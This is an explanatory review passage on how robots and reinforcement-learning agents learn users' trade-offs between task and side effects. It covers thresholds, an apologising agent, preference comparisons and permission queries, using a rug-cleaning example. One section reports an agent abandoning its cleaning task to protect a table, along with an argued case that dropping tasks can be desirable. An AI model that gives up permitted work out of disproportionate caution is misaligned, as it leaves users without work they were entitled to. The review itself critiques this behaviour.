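### Thresholds as switches

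Some agents choose among their policies using limits instead of a weight. Under thresholded lexicographic ordering, the objectives are ranked and the user sets a threshold for each. The agent first tries to bring the most important objective up to its threshold. Improvement beyond the threshold doesn't count at this stage, so the agent turns to the next objective. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of arriving within 30 minutes. Unlike a slack, this limit doesn't depend on the fastest possible time.

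Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2023), in *AI apology*, use a version in which the agent goes back to the objectives after dealing with the thresholds and improves them further in the same order. With a task and two side effects, each action gets a list of six numbers:

(min(*U*₁, *T*₁), min(*U*₂, *T*₂), min(*U*₃, *T*₃), *U*₁, *U*₂, *U*₃)

Here *U*₁ is the total task reward the agent expects if it takes the action, *U*₂ and *U*₃ are the expected totals for the two side effects (zero or negative), and *T*₁, *T*₂ and *T*₃ are the thresholds. To compare two actions, the agent finds the first place where their lists differ and takes the action with the higher number there.

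The rug example has only two objectives, so each route gets four numbers. If we rank time first and write the thresholds as limits on minutes and marks, the robot chooses as follows.

| Time limit | Limit on marks | Route |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | A |
| None | 0 | C |
| 24 minutes | None | A |
| 24 minutes | 0 | C |
| 15 minutes | 0 | B |
| None | 2 | B |

In the fifth row, for example, A and B meet the time limit but C doesn't. The robot then compares A and B on marks and picks B.

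Intermediate limits can therefore select route B, and thresholds can also express firm limits that no weighted sum can reproduce. But Harland and colleagues give each threshold only two values. One is the best result the agent can reasonably achieve, and the other is so low that every policy meets it, so each threshold is effectively either on or off. In the rug example, this leaves the first four rows of the table, which contain only routes A and C.

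An on/off switch can leave a user worse off for having complained. Someone with a *w* of 1 prefers B to A and may well frown at A's 8 marks. If the robot responds by switching on the limit of 0 marks, it takes route C, and this user's penalty rises from 18 to 24 because the robot acted as if they would accept any delay to avoid marks. The same happens to anyone whose *w* is between 2/3 and 1.75.

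### An agent that apologises

Harland and colleagues built their system, Act-Assess-Apologise, around these switches. It runs in a cycle of three stages:

1. Act: the agent takes the next action under its current thresholds.
2. Assess: it checks whether the user has become upset. If so, it looks for something it has just done that might explain this, such as moving a table out of place.
3. Apologise: it names the effect, accepts the blame and promises to avoid the effect in future. It then switches on the threshold for that effect.

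The agent's estimates of what each action leads to don't change during this process, so it needs no further training. It apologises at most once in each run, because an apology doesn't undo the side effect. It keeps the priorities it set after earlier apologies. If the user is upset about an effect that already has priority, the agent admits that it can't do any better.

The test took place in a simulated living room. The agent had to collect some rubbish and return home, which earned 50 points minus 1 for each step. It lost 50 points if it left the table out of place and another 50 if it ran over the cat's tail. Moving the table back cancelled the first penalty. Harland and colleagues designed two layouts in which the agent couldn't collect the rubbish and spare both the table and the cat. Protecting the cat was easier in layout A, and protecting the table was easier in layout B.

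Each of the three objectives had a threshold with two possible values, giving eight combinations. The agent practised for 4,000 runs while cycling through all eight. It then interacted with four simulated users, who minded about the table, the cat, both or neither. Each user interacted with ten separately trained agents, and each agent started from each of the eight combinations. The agent did ten runs without apologies, ten with them and ten more without, which showed how far its behaviour had changed.

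### What the apologies changed

The table below shows the changes that Harland and colleagues report, averaged over the eight starting combinations. The last three columns give the percentage-point change in the share of runs with each outcome. The table omits the user who minded neither effect, because the agent never apologised to them.

| Layout | User minds | Apologies | Table in place | Cat undisturbed | Task finished |
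|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Table | 345 | +51 | −14 | −44 |
| A | Cat | 86 | 0 | +8 | −3 |
| A | Both | 345 | +60 | −14 | −46 |
| B | Table | 12 | +15 | −14 | +1 |
| B | Cat | 78 | −84 | +85 | −9 |
| B | Both | 800 | +15 | −14 | +1 |

The clearest success was with the user in layout B who minded only the cat. From six of the eight starting combinations, the agent went from always disturbing the cat to never disturbing it, and it usually still collected the rubbish. It displaced the table far more often, which this user didn't mind. For every user who minded a single effect, that effect improved by a statistically significant amount. Some gains were small because there was little to fix. In layout B, the agent nearly always avoided displacing the table even before anyone complained.

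In layout A, the agent largely protected the table by giving up on the rubbish. For the four combinations that started with the task threshold on, the share of runs in which the table stayed in place rose by 70 to 90 percentage points, while the share in which the agent finished the task fell by 70 points. During training, no agent in either layout had learned the efficient route that would finish the task and spare the harder of the two things to protect. Some had found a very slow route in layout A, and others had learned to repeat a useless action for 1,000 steps. These were the policies available when the table became the priority.

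Harland and colleagues argue that abandoning a task can be desirable when the harm is serious enough. That may be right for some harms, but few people would want a cleaning robot to stop cleaning because it had moved a table. The agent could not distinguish serious harms from minor ones, because a switch contains no information about how much the user minds.

The user in layout B who minded both effects received 800 apologies, one in every run of the apology stage. The agent kept choosing the policy that protected the table but disturbed the cat. Its behaviour changed in the same way as for the user who minded only the table. The result was even worse when the agent began with only the cat's threshold switched on. It never disturbed the cat at first, but after the apologies it always disturbed the cat and never displaced the table.

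The agent decided when to apologise, and for what, with 99% accuracy for this user, but it had no policy that would fix the problem. No policy in this layout could have spared both the table and the cat and still collected the rubbish. The agent could have abandoned the rubbish or asked which side effect was worse, but when both had priority, the fixed ranking placed the table above the cat. A user who would much rather have a displaced table than a hurt cat could not express this through displeasure alone.

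### Why good policies can be missing from the set

Feedback can't select a policy that training didn't find. Harland and colleagues attribute the missing routes to limited exploration, since an agent that has found an acceptable path tends not to explore far from it. The problem wasn't easy to fix, as it remained under the best of the 18 training schedules they tried.

Thresholds can also make learning harder. Ordinary reinforcement learning estimates the rewards still to come from each place and ignores those already received. That isn't enough under a 15-minute limit, because a robot can reach the same place with different amounts of time left. If it reaches the rug after 5 minutes, it has time for a 9-minute detour, but if it arrives after 12 minutes, it doesn't.

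*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* describes another failure, in a maze where the agent must reach a goal and should avoid bad squares on the way. The only reward for the first objective comes at the goal. If later rewards count for less and the threshold is set at the full reward, only the final step meets it, so the agent concentrates on the goal and ignores the bad squares. If later rewards count in full, every step from which the goal is still reachable meets the threshold, so the agent has no reason to go there. The paper's alternative, which adjusts the policy directly instead of estimating the value of each action, avoids this problem but isn't reliable either. It found policies that succeeded at least 90% of the time in 4 of 10 training runs on a maze of this kind, and in 7 of 10 on another.

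Even after training, a policy built on thresholds may need a running count of side effects, which is hard to get in a home. Suppose a user will accept at most 4 marks in total on two rugs. Crossing the first leaves none or 4, depending on whether the robot's wheels are damp, and crossing the second always leaves 4. The robot may cross the second rug only if the first crossing left no marks, so it has to keep counting marks for as long as it is in use. A robot that uses a fixed penalty *w* per mark doesn't need the count, because the marks it has already made add the same amount to the penalty of every remaining option.

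Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* that earlier research overlooked this requirement. Extra cameras and sensors can measure the rewards in a laboratory, but the customer's robot may not have this equipment. A learned model can estimate the missing rewards, but here it would predict an average of 2 marks for the first rug. The robot would then expect 6 marks in total and always avoid the second rug, even on dry days. If designers know that the sensors will be missing, Vamplew and Foale advise training the policy with the model's estimates from the start, because the best policy may be different for a robot that can't see the rewards.

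### Blaming the right thing

In the living-room experiment, the agent could read the simulated user's mood directly, and the user became upset only about effects they minded. Harland and colleagues acknowledge that this ruled out false alarms. A real person might frown at their phone just as the robot rolls over the doormat. The robot would then apologise for the doormat and start avoiding it, and because it keeps the priorities set by earlier apologies, one misread frown could change its behaviour permanently.

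The system sometimes had trouble assigning blame even when it could see the user's mood. In layout A, where the table and the cat were close together, its accuracy averaged 94% for the user who minded the table but 9% for the one who minded the cat. The 9% understates its accuracy, because four of the eight starting combinations led to no apologies and were counted as zero. Accuracy over the other four averaged about 19%.

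Harland and colleagues suggest that the agent could also learn from the times when an effect occurs and the user doesn't react. Suppose the robot assigns a 20% probability to the user minding when it crosses the doormat. A user who minds frowns in response 80% of the time, and any user has a 5% chance of frowning for an unrelated reason. After one frown, the probability that the user minds rises to 80%. After three more crossings without a frown, it falls to 3%. The robot has to repeat the effect a few times to learn this, which is reasonable when it is crossing a doormat but not when it is running over a cat's tail.

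### Adaptive alignment

In 2024, members of the same group proposed a broader form of this approach, called adaptive alignment. The agent again learns a set of policies before it meets its users. It then watches for indirect signs of how they feel about its behaviour, reviews whether its current policy still suits them, and switches if it doesn't. Users don't have to state a preference or demonstrate a better action. The proposal is meant for diverse groups of users whose preferences change.

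It contained no experiment, and no test of it appears to have been published since. A doctoral project part-funded by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, aims to design, build and evaluate an apology component for agents, but its project page gives no results. Working systems of this kind are rare. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research on machines that apologise and found few technical contributions. Most of the research is about how people respond to apologies, and the results are mixed. In one early study, an apology made people like a robot again after a mistake but did less to restore their view of its intelligence.

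For the rug, indirect reactions are weaker evidence than corrections. When a user moves the robot from route A to route B, they pick a policy from the set. If they only sigh as the robot takes route A, the robot learns that something is wrong but still has to work out whether they would prefer B or C. It could try B first and see whether the sighing stops. But a user with a *w* of 4 might also sigh at the 2 marks route B leaves, even though they would be less happy with the 10 extra minutes that route C takes.

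## What can the agent learn by asking for comparisons?

A user who sighs at 2 marks on the rug may or may not want the robot to spend 10 more minutes avoiding them. The robot can find out by describing routes B and C and asking which the user prefers. A correction compares the robot's plan with an alternative the user chose. When the robot asks for a comparison, it chooses both options, so it can ask the question whose answer it most needs.

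The usual way to interpret the answer is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a utility *U*, and the probability that the user picks X over Y is

P(X over Y) = exp(β*U*(X)) / (exp(β*U*(X)) + exp(β*U*(Y)))

where β is the rationality parameter. On the rug, *U* is minus the route's minutes, minus *w* times its marks. For routes B and A, this reduces to the formula that turned a correction into evidence about *w*. Only the difference in utility matters, so five extra minutes on both routes would change nothing, and a user who values two routes equally picks each half the time.

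### Aiming for the middle of the interval

Suppose corrections have shown that *w* is between 2/3 and 5. To halve that interval, the robot can offer a pair of options whose break-even point is near the middle, about 2.8. The break-even point is the extra minutes the cleaner option takes, divided by the marks it avoids. For example, the robot can ask the user to choose between 10 minutes with 5 marks and 24 minutes with none. For a user with a *w* of 4, the penalties are 10 + 4 × 5 = 30 and 24, so they pick the clean option, and the interval shrinks to between 2.8 and 5. If every answer is correct and every pair splits the interval in half, five answers reduce its width from 4.33 to about 0.14.

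Asking the user to compare the three original routes can also narrow the interval. A and C are equally good when *w* is 1.75, so a user who prefers C to A has a *w* above 1.75. Corrections would not reveal this preference once the robot is following B, because this user likes B best and has no reason to correct it.

Market researchers use the same idea to learn what customers value in a product. In *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, Wei, Liu and Xu (2026) describe the standard version, in which each answer cuts the set of possible weights roughly in half. Neither option in a question should be worse than the other in every respect, because everyone would then give the same answer. Both options should be feasible, and the customer should be about equally likely to choose either. The cut should also go across the longest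 direction of the remaining set.

That last condition matters only when there are several weights. If the robot must learn a weight for seconds near the lamp as well as *w*, the possible pairs of weights form an area instead of an interval. Questions that keep cutting this area in nearly the same direction make it thinner but not shorter. Wei and colleagues prevent this by first choosing cuts at right angles to each other, then constructing a pair of options for each cut. They prove that the greatest distance across the set of possible weights shrinks by at least a constant factor with each round of questions. In their tests with weighted sums, the method converged about as fast as the standard one. Both methods assume that people always answer correctly.

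### When answers are noisy

The table shows what a robot learns when the user picks the clean option from the pair above, if the robot started with five equally likely values of *w*.

| Candidate *w* | Before the question | After, with β = 1 | After, with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

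With β = 1, the answer almost rules out the values on one side of 2.8. With β = 0.1, it only makes them less likely, so the robot has to ask more questions.

Choosing the right pair still helps. Suppose a user's *w* is 4 and β = 0.1. Fifty choices between options that trade 6 marks for 24 minutes, which break even when *w* is 4, give a standard error of about 0.5 in *w*, compared with 0.7 for fifty choices between A and B. The difference is much larger with β = 1. Choices between A and B then show only that *w* is above 2/3, while the pair that breaks even at 4 reduces the standard error to about 0.05. The robot doesn't know at the start that *w* is 4, but it can choose a pair that breaks even at its current estimate and adjust after each answer.

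Noise also changes how the number of questions grows with the precision required. Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, study a user who applies hidden weights to several objectives and answers according to the Bradley–Terry model. They show that the number of comparisons needed is proportional to *d*/ε², where *d* is the number of objectives and ε is the acceptable error, times a factor that grows slowly with the confidence required. They also show that, for any algorithm, some problem needs at least on the order of *d*/ε² comparisons. Halving the error takes four times as many answers if they are noisy, but only one more if they are perfect. The bounds leave out the constant, so we can't calculate from them whether a particular user would have to answer ten questions or a thousand.

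There can also be too many possible questions for the robot to check. Three routes across each of twenty rugs make about 3.5 billion combinations, and each question compares two of them. Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, choose the next pair to ask about by solving an optimisation problem instead of checking every pair. They keep a probability distribution over the user's weights and update it after each answer, so one mistaken answer doesn't rule out the true weights.

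### Real options and rankings

The pair with 5 marks and 24 minutes was invented, since no route across the original rug takes 10 minutes and leaves 5 marks. In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) ask only about options the agent can deliver. They argue that other options could bias the user, raise unrealistic expectations and waste time. On the original rug this leaves three pairs, which break even at 2/3, 1.75 and 5, so for a user with a *w* of 4 the robot can only learn that *w* is between 1.75 and 5. That is enough for this rug, because B is the best route throughout that range. On a rug where the exact value matters, the robot can ask about a pair of that rug's own routes.

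Zintgraf and colleagues try to find the option the user likes best rather than estimate the weights. They model the user's utility with a Gaussian process, which gives each combination of objective values an expected utility and a measure of uncertainty. They next ask about the option with the largest expected improvement over the best found so far. The utility function can have almost any shape, as long as doing better on any objective raises utility.

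The paper compares several kinds of question. In the pairwise version, the user compares each new option with the winner of the last comparison. In the ranking version, the user inserts each new option into an ordered list. Ranking can be more informative, as in the rug example. A user with a *w* of 4 who compares A with B, and then B with C, picks B both times, which puts *w* between 2/3 and 5. If the same user ranks the routes, the order is B, C, A, and the two neighbouring pairs put *w* between 1.75 and 5. Both versions give the robot two comparisons, but the ranking compares A with C instead of with B, which narrows the range.

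Zintgraf and colleagues found, in experiments with simulated users and with people, that ranking produced better estimates of utility than pairwise questions, and people liked it most. It also helped to assume at first that the user cares equally about every objective, but they had to drop this assumption after the first few answers because it held the estimate back. They then applied the method to a traffic-regulation project with the city of Amsterdam.

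### Comparisons under a weight the user is told

All these methods assume that users answer according to their own weights. Other work on comparisons and multiple objectives looks similar but addresses a different problem. In Pb-MORL, a method introduced in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025), the agent shows a teacher two short clips of behaviour along with a weight, and the teacher judges which clip is better under that weight rather than their own.

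In the rug example, the robot would ask which of A and C is better if each mark counted as 2 minutes. The penalties are 26 and 24, so the answer is C. A user whose own *w* is 0.5 should still answer C, even though they would much rather have A. The answer can therefore reveal how much time and damage each clip involves, but not the user's *w*. This is useful when the agent can't measure time and damage itself. A robot can count minutes and marks, but a car has no ready-made measure of ride comfort.

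From such answers, Pb-MORL learns a reward for each objective and a single policy that takes the weight as an input. Mu and colleagues prove that if the Pareto front is convex, a perfect teacher's answers under every weight are enough to find the whole front. If the front isn't convex, a weighted sum misses part of it, but comparisons on one objective at a time can still show which policies belong on it. The clips must be long enough, or different enough, for the better clip to come from the better policy. A clip that ends at the edge of the rug shows a dirty wheel about to roll onto it, but not the 14 minutes that a clean route would add.

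The experiments covered five simulated tasks with two to six objectives, including collecting treasure with a submarine, managing stored energy and driving on a highway. A program that knew the true rewards acted as the teacher. In each round of feedback, it judged 300 pairs of clips under each of 10 weights, giving 3,000 answers. Averaged over five training runs, Pb-MORL roughly matched an agent trained on the true rewards in two of the three standard benchmarks and came close in the third, where its policies covered less of the Pareto front. On the energy and highway tasks, its average utility was higher than that agent's.

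The teacher's answers were calculated from the true rewards, so if an agent trained on the learned rewards does better than one trained on the true rewards, the reason can't be that it knows the objectives better. Mu and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards made training more stable. On the highway, the agent with the true rewards first learned to drive too aggressively and had to recover. After training, someone still has to supply the weight. A robot could use Pb-MORL to train its policies and a few corrections to choose the weight.

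### One reward for each teacher

One person in a household may want the robot to hurry while another wants the rug clean. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) learns a separate reward from each person's comparisons, then trains a set of policies that weight those rewards differently. It doesn't learn the weights from feedback, so someone has to choose a policy from the set.

The standard form of LEMUR does not infer each teacher's trade-off either. The learner receives that trade-off in advance, and each question states a weight close to it. Adikari and colleagues also tested a version in which the learner does not use the teacher's trade-off at all and each teacher's reward is one overall score. This version still found good compromises. A robot that already counted minutes and marks could work out *w* from such a score by checking how many extra minutes lower the score as much as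 one extra mark does, but the researchers don't do this.

The experiments tested LEMUR on a simulated lunar lander, two simulated running robots and a robot arm closing a drawer. In the main tests, the teachers were two programs with conflicting aims. Hypervolume measures how good and how varied a set of policies is. On one of the running robots, a one-legged hopper, LEMUR's policies had a hypervolume of 3.67 million, compared with 2.27 million for Pb-MORL. On the other three tasks, the two methods were within one standard deviation of each other. The setup favours LEMUR, since Pb-MORL pools all the answers as if they came from one teacher.

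For the second running robot, a simulated cheetah, the standard budget was 3,900 questions per teacher. 260 questions were enough to learn adequate policies, although larger budgets gave better ones. Performance also remained reasonably good when up to 15% of the answers were wrong.

Two of the researchers then took the place of the programs. One was told to prefer fast running and the other calm, low-effort movement. Each compared 200 pairs of video clips in under 30 minutes. The first researcher's answers produced a gait with long, bounding strides, and the second's produced a low crouch. The test shows that people can answer quickly enough to train such a system, but not whether the system would find a trade-off that nobody had written down, because both researchers knew the method and had been told what to prefer.

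### When the user can't choose

The agent learns the most about *w* from a pair of options that the user finds almost equally good, but such a pair may also be the hardest to choose between. One option does better on the task and the other has fewer side effects, so a user asked to choose between B and C may well say that they can't.

Learning systems often discard answers like "I can't choose" or treat them as ties. Pb-MORL, for example, records 0.5 both when the teacher finds two clips equally good and when the teacher can't judge between them. In the rug example, treating "I can't choose between B and C" as a tie would lead the robot to conclude that *w* is 5, though the user's *w* might be 4 or 7.

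*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi et al., 2026) therefore allows four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable. "Incomparable" means that each option is better in some respect and the user won't rank them. The paper cites earlier experiments in which people deferred decisions more often when the options conflicted, and people who could defer made more consistent choices than people who had to pick.

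A model of these answers should meet some basic requirements. When one option is far better on every objective, the most likely answer should be that this option is better. The most likely answer should be "equivalent" when the options are identical, and "incomparable" when each option is far better on a different objective.

Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets these requirements has a convex loss. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the user's answers, given the difference in utility on each objective. If it were convex, or bowl-shaped, a learner would be sure to reach the best fit by going downhill.

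The proof uses a line of comparisons between two routes, where whichever route is faster also causes more side effects. The first route is far faster and causes far more side effects at one end of the line, and is far slower and causes far fewer at the other. In the middle, the two routes are identical.

1. "Incomparable" must be the likeliest of the four answers at both ends, so its probability there is above 1/4 and its loss levels off at a finite value. A convex curve that levels off at both ends is flat, so "incomparable" has the same probability all along the line.
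2. "Equivalent" must be likelier than "incomparable" in the middle, so the constant probability of "incomparable" is below 1/2.
3. If "equivalent" kept a positive probability at either end, convexity would make it at least as likely there as in the middle. It would then beat "incomparable" at that end, which the requirements forbid. Its probability must therefore fall to zero at both ends.
4. The two ordinary preferences now share more than 1/2 at each end. Neither can be as likely as "incomparable", so both must be positive, and their curves are flat too.
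5. With three of the probabilities constant, the fourth is also constant. "Equivalent" is then zero even in the middle, where it should be the likeliest answer.

In practice, training can get stuck at a fit that isn't the best, and the possible loss of accuracy grows with the share of "incomparable" answers. Drago and colleagues describe a way to find the best fit for two objectives by solving a manageable number of convex problems, but they leave the case of three objectives open.

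### A model with four answers

Their own model extends Bradley–Terry by giving each answer a score and making the answer's probability proportional to the exponential of that score. Let *x* be the first route's advantage in time and *y* its advantage in cleanliness, each measured by its worth to the user and negative if it is a disadvantage. With two objectives, the scores are as follows:

| Answer | Score |
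|---|---|
| The first is better | (*x* + *y*) / 2 |
| The second is better | −(*x* + *y*) / 2 |
| Equivalent | *a* |
| Incomparable | *g* × (size of the gap between *x* and *y*) / √2 + *b* |

Here *a* and *b* are the user's general tendencies to call options equivalent or incomparable, and *g* is their sensitivity to conflict.

For a user with a *w* of 4, B's advantage over C is 10 in time and −8 in cleanliness. With the values from the paper's simulation (*a* = 1, *b* = 0 and *g* = 0.5), the model predicts that this user will answer "incomparable" 99% of the time. B's advantage over A is −4 in time and 24 in cleanliness, so the predicted answers are B 53% of the time and "incomparable" 47% of the time. These values weren't fitted to real people, but they show how the most evenly balanced questions could produce the fewest clear choices. A robot may learn such a user's *w* faster from more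 lopsided pairs.

The clear choices remain as useful as before. The odds that the user picks the first route over the second are exp(*x* + *y*), where *x* + *y* is the difference in total utility. These are the same odds as in the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1. For B and C, the difference is 10 − 2*w*.

What the four answers reveal together depends on the number of objectives. Drago and colleagues assume that utility is a weighted sum of known features, and that the comparisons are varied enough. Even unlimited answers then determine the following:

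- The total utility of every route, whatever the number of objectives. If the features are minutes and marks, this is enough to work out *w*.
- With two objectives, also how the total divides between them, except for which objective is which and how strongly they conflict. A user with a strong conflict and low sensitivity gives the same answers as one with a weak conflict and high sensitivity.
- With three or more objectives, only the total and how the amount of conflict in one pair of routes compares with that in another. The absolute amount again can't be separated from the user's sensitivity, and infinitely many ways of dividing the total into objectives would produce the same answers.

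For two objectives, any policy that is best for some weighting of the learned rewards is also best for some weighting of the true rewards. But the robot may miss part of the front if it overestimates the sensitivity to conflict.

In a small simulation, a program that followed the model answered 5,000 comparisons of movements on a 5-by-5 grid, and the researchers averaged the results of ten runs. With two objectives, reaching a target and staying near the top row, the learner recovered both almost exactly, apart from a constant. With a third objective, avoiding obstacles, it wrongly attributed part of the obstacle penalty to the other two. No people took part, so it remains unknown whether real users distinguish "equivalent" from "incomparable" as the model assumes.

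### Asking for permission

A robot can also ask the user what it may change, instead of asking for a comparison between two routes. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) sort the features of the robot's surroundings into those it may change, those it must leave alone and those it is unsure about. The robot leaves the uncertain features alone until the user gives permission to change them. It asks about a limited number of them, skipping any that no worthwhile plan would change.

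For each possible question, the robot works out how much it could lose in the worst case after hearing the answer, and it asks the question for which this loss is smallest. Suppose the robot can ask one question, and a route that changes nothing takes 24 minutes, one that dirties the rug takes 10, and one that moves a chair takes 16.

| Question | Worst case | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | The user would have allowed dirt on the rug | 14 |
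| May I dirty the rug? | No, but the user would have let it move the chair | 8 |
| May I move the chair? | No, but the user would have allowed dirt on the rug | 14 |

The agent should ask about the rug. In experiments, Zhang, Durfee and Singh's method found such questions much faster than a more exhaustive search did, and its questions were better than those from the best heuristic known at the time.

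Asking permission works well for effects that a user either accepts or doesn't, such as opening a private drawer. It works less well for learning the trade-off weight. A user with a *w* of 4 would accept 2 marks to save 10 minutes but not 8 marks to save 14. They have no good answer to "may I dirty the rug?", because a yes would allow both and a no would forbid both.

### Questions or corrections?

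Comparisons give clearer evidence than silence during a run, which is ambiguous, because the user states an answer whichever option they prefer. If the robot asks about B and C, either answer takes about the same effort, so effort doesn't shift the limits on *w* as it does with corrections. The robot can also choose the break-even point.

In a comparison, the user reads "14 minutes" or watches a short clip, and may judge the delay differently when they have to wait through it. A correction concerns a real route in a real room, and the user has some reason to care about it.

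The user's effort depends mostly on what the agent has to learn. A user who answers each question in 9 seconds, like the two researchers who taught LEMUR, could narrow *w* considerably in a minute if their answers were reliable. Learning the rewards themselves takes much longer. At the same pace, LEMUR's standard budget of 3,900 questions would take each teacher almost ten hours, and a single round of feedback for Pb-MORL would take seven and a half. Corrections take little extra effort if the user is already watching the agent, but they aren't possible otherwise. None of these studies had the same people teach a trade-off weight both by answering questions and by correcting a robot, so none directly measured which takes less effort.

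Whether a question is worth asking depends on what the robot is about to do. If it knows that *w* is between 2/3 and 5, asking about the original rug gains nothing, because every answer leads to route B. On the second rug, the choice between crossing and going around depends on whether *w* is above 2. If all values in the interval are equally likely, going around without asking makes the penalty about one minute higher than necessary on average. Asking "across or around?" removes that extra penalty, so a question that takes a few seconds is worthwhile, but one that calls the user away from a meeting probably isn't.

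The robot can ask for comparisons before it reaches the rug, but the user can correct it only after it has set off, perhaps after it has left the first marks. Waiting for a correction does little harm if the rug is washable, but much more if the side effect is a broken vase.

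## What if no single weight describes the user?

Most of the methods so far assume that some value of *w* describes the user and that the robot only has to find it. Suppose the robot discovers a fourth route across the room, D, which clips the edge of the rug, takes 20 minutes and leaves 1 mark. No other route beats D on both time and marks, since A and B leave more marks and C takes longer. But no weight selects D, because *w* would have to be above 6 for D to beat B (20 + *w* < 14 + 2*w*) and below 4 for D to beat C (20 + *w* < 24).

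| *w* | Penalty of B | Penalty of C | Penalty of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 24 | 23 |
| 5 | 24 | 24 | 25 |
| 7 | 28 | 24 | 27 |

Halfway between B and C is a blend of 19 minutes and 1 mark. Some weight would select D if it took less than 19 minutes, but it takes 20. In the standard terminology, which Ceyhan (2026) uses in *ParetoChat*, weighted sums generally find only the "supported" points of a Pareto front, and D is unsupported. Raising *w* past 5 makes the robot jump from B to C. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) shows the same jump on a front where every point between the two ends is unsupported, so every weight selects one end or the other.

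*Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization* (2023) points out that researchers usually model people's preferences about robots as weighted sums, although even simple planning problems have intermediate trade-offs that no weights produce. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives an example with three policies on the Pareto front, in which a weighted sum finds two but misses the one with the highest value.

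A user could easily want route D. For example, they might be able to wipe away a single mark in a minute but have to call a cleaner for two or more, which is as bad for them as waiting 30 minutes. Their penalties would then be 40 for A, 44 for B, 24 for C and 21 for D.

### Corrections that never end

The additive rule with a step size of 1 had earlier reached *w* = 4.5. If this user now takes over the robot, the following happens:

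1. At 4.5, the robot takes B. The user corrects it to D, which removes 1 mark, so *w* rises to 5.5.
2. At 5.5, the robot takes C. The user corrects it to D, which adds 1 mark, so *w* falls to 4.5.
3. The robot takes B again, and the cycle repeats without end.

Shrinking the step stopped *w* from cycling in the earlier example, where a step size of 3 was too large. Here, a shrinking step brings *w* closer and closer to 5, but the robot still switches between B and C. It never takes route D, even though the user never makes a mistake.

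This is a known property of the perceptron, the learning rule that the preference perceptron adapts. The number of corrections is limited if some set of weights fits all the data. Otherwise the corrections may never end, but the weights stay within bounds, a result called the perceptron cycling theorem. *Herding as a Learning System with Edge-of-Chaos Dynamics* (2016) and *A Robust Perceptron Cycling Theorem and Applications* (2026) both explain it. The robot's estimate can therefore look reasonable even while the user corrects the robot every day, so checking for a weight that grows without limit would not reveal the problem.

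### How the robot could notice

The first correction implies that *w* is above 6, and the second implies that it is below 4. No weight satisfies both, so a robot that keeps an interval of possible weights is left with an empty interval.

A robot that allows for mistakes needs a little longer to notice that no single weight fits. With β = 1, the weight that best explains the two corrections is 5, which gives each a probability of only 27%, or 7% for the pair. After three rounds of the cycle, the probability is down to 0.04%. If the robot is also estimating β, it may conclude instead that the user is choosing almost at random. But someone who tossed a coin each time would sometimes leave the robot on B, and would choose D twenty times in a row only about once in a million. Learning methods that ignore corrections they can't explain throw away the evidence that the model is wrong.

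The robot should still consider other explanations. Route D may avoid a creaky floorboard that the robot doesn't measure, in which case the user would stop preferring D in a room without one. The user may also have changed their mind, but a single change would reverse the corrections once, not every time the robot switches route. The robot could confirm the pattern without waiting for more corrections by asking the user to choose between D and B, and then between D and C.

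### Setting a limit

The simplest alternative for this user is a threshold. The robot takes the quickest route that leaves at most 1 mark, which is route D. The two corrections set this threshold exactly, because the user accepts 1 mark and rejects 2.

A user can also state a limit in words. ParetoChat is an interface that uses a language model to turn requests into settings for an optimisation program, so someone could tell it that one mark is fine but two are not. Ceyhan tried it on assigning couriers to orders at a delivery company and found that it sometimes mistranslated preferences, which is a reason to let users see and correct the settings. An older method that Ceyhan describes, NIMBUS, avoids this translation. The user looks at a solution and labels each objective as one to improve, improve up to some level, keep, or allow to get worse. For route B, this user would ask to reduce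 the marks to 1 and allow the time to get worse.

A threshold is a poor model of a user who would sometimes exceed it to save time. The robot would spend 90 minutes to avoid a second mark, even for someone who would rather pay the cleaner and save an hour. Two corrections can't show whether the user would make that trade, so the robot would need feedback from rooms where staying within the threshold takes much longer.

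A slack can also select D. The fastest route takes 10 minutes, so any slack from 10 to just under 14 minutes allows D but rules out C. The same two corrections set this range, but this user chose D because of the cleaner, not because they had 10 minutes to spare. On the third rug from earlier, where avoiding one mark takes 12 extra minutes, a robot with a slack of 13 would take the detour to save the user one minute of wiping.

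### Between a sum and a maximum

Other rules keep a single adjustable number but combine minutes and marks differently. Under the weighted maximum, a route's penalty on the rug would be its minutes or *m* times its marks, whichever is larger. The robot would then take A when *m* is below 1.75, B from 1.75 to 10, D from 10 to 24, and C above 24, so each route is chosen for some range of *m*.

The weighted maximum also fails to separate some routes that differ in side effects. If *m* is 12, a route that takes 20 minutes scores 20 whether it leaves 1 mark or none, so the robot needs a second rule to break such ties. Training also may not find a solution even if the scoring rule can represent it. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compared weighted sums with Chebyshev scalarisation, a relative of the weighted maximum that measures distances from an ideal point. Chebyshev scalarisation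 found solutions in the gaps that weighted sums miss, but it was the better method in only one of the two experiments.

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, look for something between a sum and a maximum. Maximin means making the worst-off objective as good as possible. Their softer versions pass each objective through a curve that makes large losses count for more than their size, then add up the results. The simplest for the rug leaves the task reward alone and squares the side effect:

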